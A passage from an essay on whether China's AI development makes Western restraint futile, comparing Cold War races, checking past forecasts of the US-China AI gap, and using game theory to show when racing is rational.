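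Truman's order then sped up the Soviet programme. Within four days, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a senior Soviet committee was discussing how to speed up the work. By the end of February the government had ordered a one-megaton bomb for 1954. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake, which yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the largest American bomb that used no fusion. The huge American test of March 1954 also helped the Soviet programme, by showing its physicists that a much better design existed. They had ruled out two of their own designs, so they concentrated on the remaining possibility, found the key mechanism within about two months and tested it in November 1955. This was an example of drafting, in the sense used for Chinese AI developers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) goes further, arguing that fallout from American tests gave other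 countries essential information about how to build the bomb.

York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, estimated what would have happened if Truman had followed the advisers' recommendation. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started its own programme after detecting the 1953 Soviet test. In his worst plausible case, the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb still comes in November 1955, and the American one comes between September 1955 and April 1956. In the case he thought most likely, Soviet physicists don't have the American tests to spur them and succeed only in 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. He thought the atomic stockpile would have kept the United States safe in the meantime in either case, because building up an arsenal takes years after a first test.

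Lewis Strauss, the Atomic Energy Commission member who had pushed hardest for the Super, believed such a delay would have left the country at Moscow's mercy. Bundy agrees with York on the technical question but thinks no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Goncharov, writing two decades after York, supports York's guess that American tests helped the Soviet Union. But he also mentions that Soviet physicists were looking for a two-stage design before the first big American test in 1952, so restraint might have gained less time than York hoped.

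Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, but should have had a third, which was to propose to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without testing it, and foreign instruments could detect a test, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, but no official developed the idea, partly because the debate was extremely secret. Stalin might well have refused, but neither government ever asked the other, and both went on to build thousands of hydrogen bombs.

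### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the summer and autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts knew that the missile worked but not how many the Soviet Union was making, so they estimated how many it could make if it tried hard. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting.

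| When the forecast was made | By whom | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies together | Up to 10 prototypes by some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies together | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence | 50 by mid-1960, 250 by mid-1961, 500 by mid-1962, 800 by mid-1963 |
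| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies together | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The Air Force figures come from Weapons and Warfare, a history blog. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives the agencies' joint forecast for mid-1961 as 140 to 200 missiles on launchers. In 1959 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Military Wiki puts the actual Soviet number at the time of the panic at four, including prototypes. It is a weak source for an exact count, but even the agencies' own revised figure for 1961 was less than a fifth of their forecast.

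The CIA (1975) recounts that spies, intercepted communications and satellite photographs settled the question in late 1961. Even then, the head of Air Force intelligence dissented in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*. He argued that the Soviet Union probably had about 50 launchers, partly because its first missile had been ready for more than 18 months and partly because its foreign policy was so aggressive. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, which gave it an interest in a high estimate. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made lower, more accurate estimates, so the lack of photographs explains only part of the American error.

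The error had political consequences before anyone corrected it. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap from 1958. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on it, but he kept them secret and most of his critics didn't believe his reassurances. The gap was widening in America's favour. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the scare mainly on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was judging its own work, but without Sputnik, people would probably have been more sceptical of a forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles.

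Kennedy's administration expanded the missile force anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union eventually built up too, and by mid-1964 American analysts estimated that it had 205 to 235 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian. The American build-up was probably one reason, though Soviet commanders would have wanted more than a handful of missiles in any case. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield uses this case and the German bomb to warn people who think they are in an AI race. He argues that both times, able and well-meaning people supported racing a rival who was not racing. An alarmist could fairly reply that the Soviet Union did build the missiles, about three years later than predicted.

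### Biological weapons after 1969

By the late 1960s the United States had weapons containing anthrax, tularemia, botulinum toxin and four other agents. Developing them had taken 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. American intelligence officers suspected that the Soviet Union had such weapons too but knew little about them.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Research on defences continued. A six-month review by every relevant agency had found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Their effects were hard to predict or control, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972 Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries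 signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that there was a weapons programme, but did not understand its size until scientists began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

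This case offers the strongest support for distrusting restraint. The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme, and its opponents took well over a decade to learn the programme's extent. American restraint didn't even earn much trust. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme.

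Even so, it is hard to show that Nixon should have kept the weapons. American anthrax bombs would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and the nuclear arsenal still gave Moscow a strong reason not to attack. The people of Sverdlovsk would have been no safer with a larger American programme. The West lacked a way to know that the treaty was failing. If it had known, it might have spent more on vaccines and detection.

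### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 Kennedy promised that America would develop a supersonic airliner "superior to that being built in any other country of the world". Gizmodo describes the speech as the start of a three-way race. Britain and France were developing Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was designing the Tupolev Tu-144. This time the rival programmes were no secret, since all three governments wanted customers and publicity. Americans who supported the project expected the foreign planes to fly and take business from American manufacturers.

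Congress stopped funding the project anyway. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against the $134 million needed to keep it going for a few more months, NZPA-Reuter reported. Economists thought it a waste of public money, and environmentalists objected to the aircraft's effects. Soon afterwards Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* suggested that foreign competition might force a later Congress to revive the project.

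The prediction about the rivals was correct, and both the Tu-144 and Concorde entered service. But a Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Tu-144 didn't carry passengers until November 1977, and the Soviet Union withdrew it less than a year later after a fire in flight, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Concorde flew until 2003, but it was noisy, expensive to run and dependent on government subsidies. Boeing kept selling slower, cheaper aircraft to most of the world's airlines.

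The project had cost about $860 million when it was cancelled, and settling the government's contracts would bring the total to about $1.1 billion. The cancellation also led to 7,500 layoffs during a slump at Boeing, according to HistoryLink. But most of the money had already been spent, and finishing the aircraft would have cost much more. Supporters had predicted well what other countries would build but misjudged what it would be worth.

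### Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982 to 1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason by logical inference, using many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that over its lifetime the project received 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

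Western governments reacted as if Japan might take over the computer industry. The *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes European officials leaving the project's conference convinced that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research. Japanese companies had already taken large shares of the markets for cars and consumer electronics, so the fear had some basis. A paper from the 1980s, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), describes nearly unanimous agreement that America had to stay dominant in computing for national security. It gives "past experience in other industries" as the reason for worrying about Japan.

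American companies then formed a research consortium called MCC, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Program, which spent about $1 billion over ten years pursuing machine intelligence. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which cost about £350 million in public and private money, and the European Commission set up ESPRIT.

Japan carried out its plan, but the computers failed commercially. They depended on specialised hardware, while ordinary machines were getting faster and cheaper every year. In June 1992 the New York Times called the project "Japan's Lost Generation", in an article summarised by Watkins. Japanese executives pointed out that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. The Western programmes had similar side benefits. Joint research became normal among companies and universities in different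 European countries, which had hardly worked together before. DARPA did not get its intelligent machines, but it funded useful work on hardware and software.

Western officials had good evidence that Japan was committed to the project but very little evidence that its technical approach would work. Japan's earlier successes were in products that other countries had invented, so they were a poor guide to how well it would invent a new kind of computer.

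### Sorting the cases

The table separates two questions that the inevitability claim tends to merge. Where the United States or its allies did not hold back, the answer to the second question is a judgement about what would have happened if they had held back.

| Case | Did the rival go ahead? | Did that make restraint a mistake, or would it have? | An important difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
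| German atomic bomb | No, it stayed at the research stage | No, but nobody could know that in 1942 | Chinese companies publish and sell their models, so outsiders can test them |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, it was at work by 1948 | Probably not, though Strauss disagreed | A bomb needs a test that other countries can detect, while a company can train a model unseen |
| Missile gap | Yes, but much more slowly than forecast | No, a smaller build-up would have been enough | Satellites can count missiles but can't measure what a model can do |
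| Biological weapons | Yes, secretly and on a huge scale | Probably not, because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack | The US gave up weapons it hardly wanted, while AI is valuable to its economy and armed forces |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes, openly | No, the aircraft lost money | AI already has more than a billion users and many military uses |
| Fifth Generation computers | Yes, but the approach failed | Probably not | Chinese models already work and are only months behind American ones |

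The rival went ahead in some form in five of the six cases, so these cases give no reason to dismiss a prediction that China will do the same. The weaker step was usually the inference from "they will build it" to "we must build it too, and quickly". It is not clear in any of the cases that holding back would have led to disaster.

But that result depends heavily on the choice of cases. All six are famous, and exaggerated scares make better stories than justified ones. A different list could include the 1930s, when Britain and France rearmed more slowly than Germany did, before France fell in 1940. Historians still argue over how much slow rearmament contributed to that defeat, but few would call it harmless. The second column of answers also depends on guesses about events that never happened. York's reconstruction is unusually careful, but he had worked on nuclear weapons and knew the outcome.

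The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons are the closest parallels, because in both cases a hostile rival was building something dangerous. The argument for restraint depended each time on the large nuclear arsenal that the United States already had. That arsenal would still deter a Chinese nuclear attack, but it offers much less protection against AI systems that break into power grids, or against a country that uses AI to do most of the world's research.

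## Forecasting Chinese AI without false certainty

People have published forecasts about Chinese AI with specific dates since at least 2017, so some are now old enough to check. Some forecasters expected China to be ahead by now, while others expected it to lack the chips or the interest to compete. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, which is a fair standard for judging most of these forecasts.

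### The record since 2017

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, based a forecast on its timetable, saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. In the same conversation, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he assumed that the American lead would last another five years, which doesn't fit with China catching up in three. The best models were still American in both 2020 and 2025.

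Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in AI start-ups in China and the US, said in September 2018 that China would take the lead in AI in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports that he put the US at least ten years ahead in fundamental research but thought this gave it little advantage, because academics publish their work. Five years later the best models were still American. Lee was right that followers learn from published research, but by 2023 the leading American companies had stopped publishing how they built their best models.

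Schmidt's later estimates changed sharply within six months. In May 2024 he said the US was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. That November he told CNN (2024) that a two-year American advantage "looks like it's over", because China had released three models in a month that seemed as powerful as American ones. By Epoch's measure, his May figure was at least ten months too high and his November figure at least four months too low.

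Schmidt's advice changed much less than his estimates of the lead. In 2017 he wanted more public money for research. In 2020 he warned that China would lead unless the US spent billions more (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In May 2024, when the US lead was supposedly an eternity, he warned that premature regulation could hurt American competitiveness (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). If someone recommends speed whether the lead is three years or zero, their estimate of the lead probably isn't why they recommend it.

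Other people made the opposite mistake after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. The LessWrong post *Why were we wrong about China and AI?* collects examples, including a claim that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete over AGI. Yet during 2024 Chinese models came close to parity on two important benchmarks where they had trailed by double digits, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). China did have a shortage of chips, and at a Beijing conference in January 2026, Chinese executives said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than theirs, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But people who expected the shortage to produce an equally large gap between models overlooked how much computing power a follower can save by building on the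 leader's work.

The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It scored 79.8 percent on a hard mathematics exam, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, which was four months older. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser until that month, later said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that R1 had largely caught the world by surprise. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek had been doing.

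Some people did anticipate it. People in China's AI industry were already talking about DeepSeek perhaps six months before R1, according to Grace Shao, who hosts the podcast AI Proem. In October 2024 the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that an open model would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year, though it didn't say the model would be Chinese. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled expecting some unknown Chinese laboratory to do something great soon, but thought this too vague to count as a prediction. It would have been a good one if the commenter had specified a test, a score and a deadline.

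After R1, some forecasters overcorrected. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, the Chinese government pools almost half the country's AI compute in one collective by mid-2026 and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a single site. No such project was publicly known by December 2026. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) was more restrained, judging that China was three to six months behind the United States and unlikely to take a lasting lead before 2030. That forecast looks accurate so far, but the period it covers isn't over.

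At the January 2026 conference, Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Lin's forecast is easier to use because he gave a probability.

### Why so many were too certain

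Schmidt's 2017 dates came from a government plan. Such plans describe what officials want, and they can be poor forecasts even when the country does well. According to Kai-Fu Lee, whose account Harvard's Belfer Center follows, Beijing chose five national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Of these, only Alibaba is now among the best-known Chinese developers of frontier models. Two others in that group, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not exist in 2017.

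People also treat the Chinese state as a single actor and infer its intentions from one statement. When Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI in July 2026, some observers concluded that China had settled its policy on open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi turned next to security and control. That month, officials were also discussing limits on exporting open models.

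Forecasts can also go wrong by generalising from one company to the whole country. Graylin reports that Z.ai earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own systems, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent by selling access abroad. Export limits could therefore ruin MiniMax but barely affect Z.ai. Graylin accepts that the state can still redirect companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, so forecasters have to specify whether they are predicting a company's plans or the government's.

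Secrecy should make forecasters less sure, but many assume an answer instead. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes policy discussions at a Berkeley conference that took it as a premise that China will never slow down. Some participants were technical staff at frontier developers. On CFR's podcast *The Myth of the AI Race*, Graylin called the idea that China wouldn't slow if America did "complete BS", but neither he nor the conference participants offered a probability.

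Vague wording then keeps forecasters from finding out that they were wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) called the US-China performance gap "effectively closed", while Qian wrote in December that China was "nowhere close to catching up" in general capabilities. They used different measures. Stanford's came from a site where people vote for one of two models' answers, and a 39-point gap there means only that people prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time.

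Even careful forecasters can grade their own predictions leniently. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. Before grading the prediction, it explained in *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that a win on a narrow subtask would not count. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web development, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* records the prediction as a hit. By the earlier standard, the prediction should have been graded a partial success at best.

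The argument on LessWrong shows how hard it is to fix this afterwards. The post's author wanted people who had said China wasn't racing to admit their mistake. One of them proposed to test for racing by checking whether a government had gathered large amounts of compute into a national or state-contracted project. The author rejected the test because China had caught up and so, in his view, was obviously racing. They had been using "racing" for different events, so no evidence about DeepSeek could settle who was right.

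Many forecasters also gain if people believe them. Arbel and Tokson report that advertisements in the 2025 campaign against state AI laws warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Graylin thinks AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money, are the loudest in claiming that whoever reaches AGI first will have a permanent advantage. He has interests too, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Chinese executives may want to sound weak to Washington and strong to investors. In the week before the January conference, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion in Hong Kong. A forecaster's interest is a reason to check the forecast against other evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast true.

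### Qian's six "but China" perceptions

On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but when she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. She attributes this partly to six beliefs about Chinese strengths, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens once models exist (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy).

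The talent argument is that China trains huge numbers of engineers and that its star researchers are going home. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. The figure of 87 is good evidence against a general exodus, but it leaves out researchers who never went to America, and DeepSeek's success suggests that they matter. Its small staff could also be a sign of how good those researchers are. Qian's conclusion is safer for a slowdown of about a year than for one of a decade, because a country can't train a new generation of researchers in a year.

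China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that it produces less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, but neither point matters much to a data centre, which needs spare power at one site. Her stronger reply is that China lacks the chips to use the power, and a rough calculation supports her. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate puts China's AI compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. That many H100s and their cooling would need about 4 gigawatts, while China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts on average. Chinese-made chips use more power for the same work, but even several times as much would be only a percent or two of the supply. Electricity would give China a real advantage only if its chip shortage ended.

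China's state surveillance and vast domestic internet probably give its AI developers less of a data advantage than some people claim. Street-camera footage seems unlikely to help a model write software. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that apps such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting what their users write. Chinese and American developers therefore train their models mostly on the same Western internet. Qian also cites an estimate that this stage, called pre-training, would fall from 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. That decline doesn't prove that the data matters less, since a model still needs pre-training.

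China's strengths in using AI are more solid. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Graylin adds that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Some people conclude that the frontier is America's only advantage and that it shouldn't give up any of it. Qian objects that these strengths do little to bring the next frontier model closer. Someone who cares mainly about economic power could reply that use matters more than the frontier. But then slower frontier training would hurt America less, since its companies could keep selling and improving products based on their existing models.

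### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about a rival can also change the rival's behaviour. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a two-country race to decisive AI superiority is mostly American-made, and that acting on it could provoke such a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) still quotes him as accepting that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would have a strong reason to start racing.

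Arbel and Tokson call this kind of provocation a security dilemma, because what one country does to protect itself looks like a threat to the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid giving it a reason to.

The main reply is that China's ambitions came first. In the Belfer Center's account, they began when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best player of the board game Go. Chinese leaders saw this as a "Sputnik moment", and Xi set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. This was years before the White House published its plan "Winning the Race".

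Both accounts can be partly right. The Chinese targets were for leadership in an industry, a much smaller ambition than being first to superintelligence. China was also reacting to what a Western company had built, regardless of what Western politicians were saying. Schmidt watched an AlphaGo match in China in 2017 and was struck that the country's top computer scientists had all come. Months later he cited the Chinese plan as a reason for America to spend more. If Chinese leaders respond mainly to achievements, gentler American language would do little to calm them, but slower visible progress might.

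By December 2026, American politicians had talked loudly about an AI race for two years, and China still had no known crash programme to build superintelligence. So far, the talk seems to have provoked Beijing less than critics of such talk feared, though a government that felt provoked might not announce its response.

People can also respond to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. *Google Exec* (2017) reports that Schmidt expected China to pull ahead only if America didn't change its mindset. America later restricted chip exports and its companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, so he could say people had listened. The LessWrong post criticises the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy for having said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He replied that only American companies were stoking the race at the time, and that others had joined it since. Either defence may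 be true, but nobody can check it unless the forecaster stated the condition in advance.

### What Philip Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored roughly 28,000 of these forecasts. As a group, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better, though journalists contacted them less often.

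Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Starting in 2011, he and Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The best 2 percent, whom they called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year. About an hour of training in probability helped ordinary volunteers, as did working in teams and making small, frequent revisions to their estimates.

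These results have limits that matter for China. Most tournament questions had an answer within a year, and the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Good general habits also don't guarantee good forecasts about AI. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped organise, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. AI specialists, who had given it about a 9 percent chance, were also badly wrong, though less so.

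### Making a forecast about a slowdown

A forecast needs a defined event and a date. "China will win" has neither, so it can't be scored. Someone considering a slowdown could instead ask whether, on 31 December 2027, a company based in mainland China will have the highest-scoring released model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The date matters as much as the event. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war within a year. This was wrong in 2019 but right by 2022, and most of the report's other missed predictions also came true late.

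**A good forecast starts from a base rate**, which is how often similar things have happened before. No Chinese model led the index at the end of 2023, 2024 or 2025, and none was close in early December 2026. A common rule for short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns zero out of four into one out of six, or 17 percent. That is probably too high, because a lead of several months rarely vanishes at random. As a check, Lin's 20 percent chance over three to five years, spread evenly, is between 4 and 7 percent a year. About 5 percent is a reasonable starting point.

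**Each policy needs its own forecast.** Suppose the 5 percent applies if American developers carry on as they are. If they instead halved their compute throughout 2027, their lead would eventually fall from 6.5 months to between 3.25 and 4.9, by the Institute for Progress's figures. China would then be more likely to get ahead, and an illustrative forecast might be 15 percent. The slowdown would therefore raise China's estimated chance of getting ahead by ten percentage points. A complete halt would need a separate forecast, with a much higher number.

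A conditional forecast can still mislead if whatever brings about the condition also affects the outcome. For example, American companies might slow down after a frightening accident, which would probably make Chinese companies more careful too. China would then seem less likely to overtake a slower America, but partly because of the accident rather than the slowdown. Forecasters therefore need to estimate what the slowdown itself would change. AI systems can help with ordinary forecasting questions, on which they now match or beat the best human forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

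**Forecasts should include a range.** In April 2026 forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, estimated when an open model would match Anthropic's Mythos. Their average was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. For the question about overtaking, a forecaster might give 2 to 10 percent without a slowdown and 5 to 30 percent with one. Slowing down could then raise the probability by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, and a politician who hears only "ten points" would trust the forecast too much.

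Forecasters should write down in advance what would change their numbers, because this makes awkward news harder to explain away. A successful frontier training run on Huawei chips should raise both numbers, as should generous licences under the November rule on overseas data centres. Both should fall if better defences against distillation keep delaying Chinese releases.

Once the outcome is known, forecasters usually grade a prediction with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Sentinel has also given a 73 percent chance, with a range of 65 to 80, that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. If one does, Sentinel's Brier score will be (0.73 − 1)², or about 0.07. If none does, it will be 0.73²,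 or about 0.53. The table compares Sentinel with a forecaster who leans neither way and one who is nearly certain.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 73 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 73 percent | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 95 percent | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The nearly certain forecaster will look best if the model arrives in time. But over many questions like this, he would do hardly better than the one who gives even odds, because his occasional misses would lower his score so much. A single result therefore can't show who forecasts well. Even when 73 percent is the right forecast, the event will fail to happen about one time in four.

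Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. If American developers don't slow down in 2027, nobody will learn whether the 15 percent estimate was right. The best available check is the forecaster's record on related questions that get answered, such as how many months a Chinese company needs to match a particular American model, or whether it releases its next model on time.

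## Working out when the claim should change a decision

Even if a Western government knew for certain that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed through an American slowdown, it would still need to know two things before deciding what to do: how much danger America would add by rushing too, and how much it would lose by coming second. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought America could tolerate coming second.

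Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the forecast matters.

### What turns one game into the other

People who think the race cannot stop usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," a claim that the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. The alternative is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. Writers on AI also call this a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

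*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the think tank RAND, shows how one model can produce either game. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. If they move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that speeds up alone improves its odds, but if either speeds up, both face the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

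Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Say that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 40, and that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. Speeding up alone then gains 20 percent of the 60-point difference, or 12 points, before counting the danger. If the shared cost of the danger is only 5 points, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (the American score comes first in each cell):

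| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 53, 77 |
| **US speeds up** | 77, 53 | 65, 65 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores more by speeding up, and the same is true for China. Both end up with 65 when they could have had 70. Now raise the cost of the danger to 20 points and leave everything else alone:

| | China holds back | China speeds up |
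|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 38, 62 |
| **US speeds up** | 62, 38 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, so this is an assurance game. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the shared cost passes 12 points, the amount a country gains by speeding up alone. In RAND's notation, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. A and B are the values of coming first and second, c is the shared cost, and x is the chance that a country comes first if it holds back while its rival speeds up. The game can therefore be an assurance game even for someone who dreads a Chinese lead, if they think speeding up is very dangerous or does little to change who comes first.

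In both tables, if China is certain to speed up, the United States gains 12 points by speeding up too. On these assumptions, the inevitability claim does settle the choice if it is true, because one hurrying country already causes all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and if each programme carries its own risk of an accident, it is doubtful. Suppose a second hurrying country lowers each country's score by another 15 points. When both speed up, each scores 35, while a country that holds back alone scores 38. The United States should then hold back even if it knows that China won't.

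*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to become an assurance game. It assumes that a side that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or fails and dooms everyone. The threshold is a probability of doom above 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. That is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it is equally bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, so the essay concludes that, by their own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible. A commenter replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would make r much smaller and raise the threshold.

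The essay also points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. That is correct, but the fear of losing does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 56 percent. If losing is three times as bad, the limit falls to 38 percent. Two governments can therefore be in an assurance game and still race because neither trusts the other enough, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways to verify what a rival is doing.

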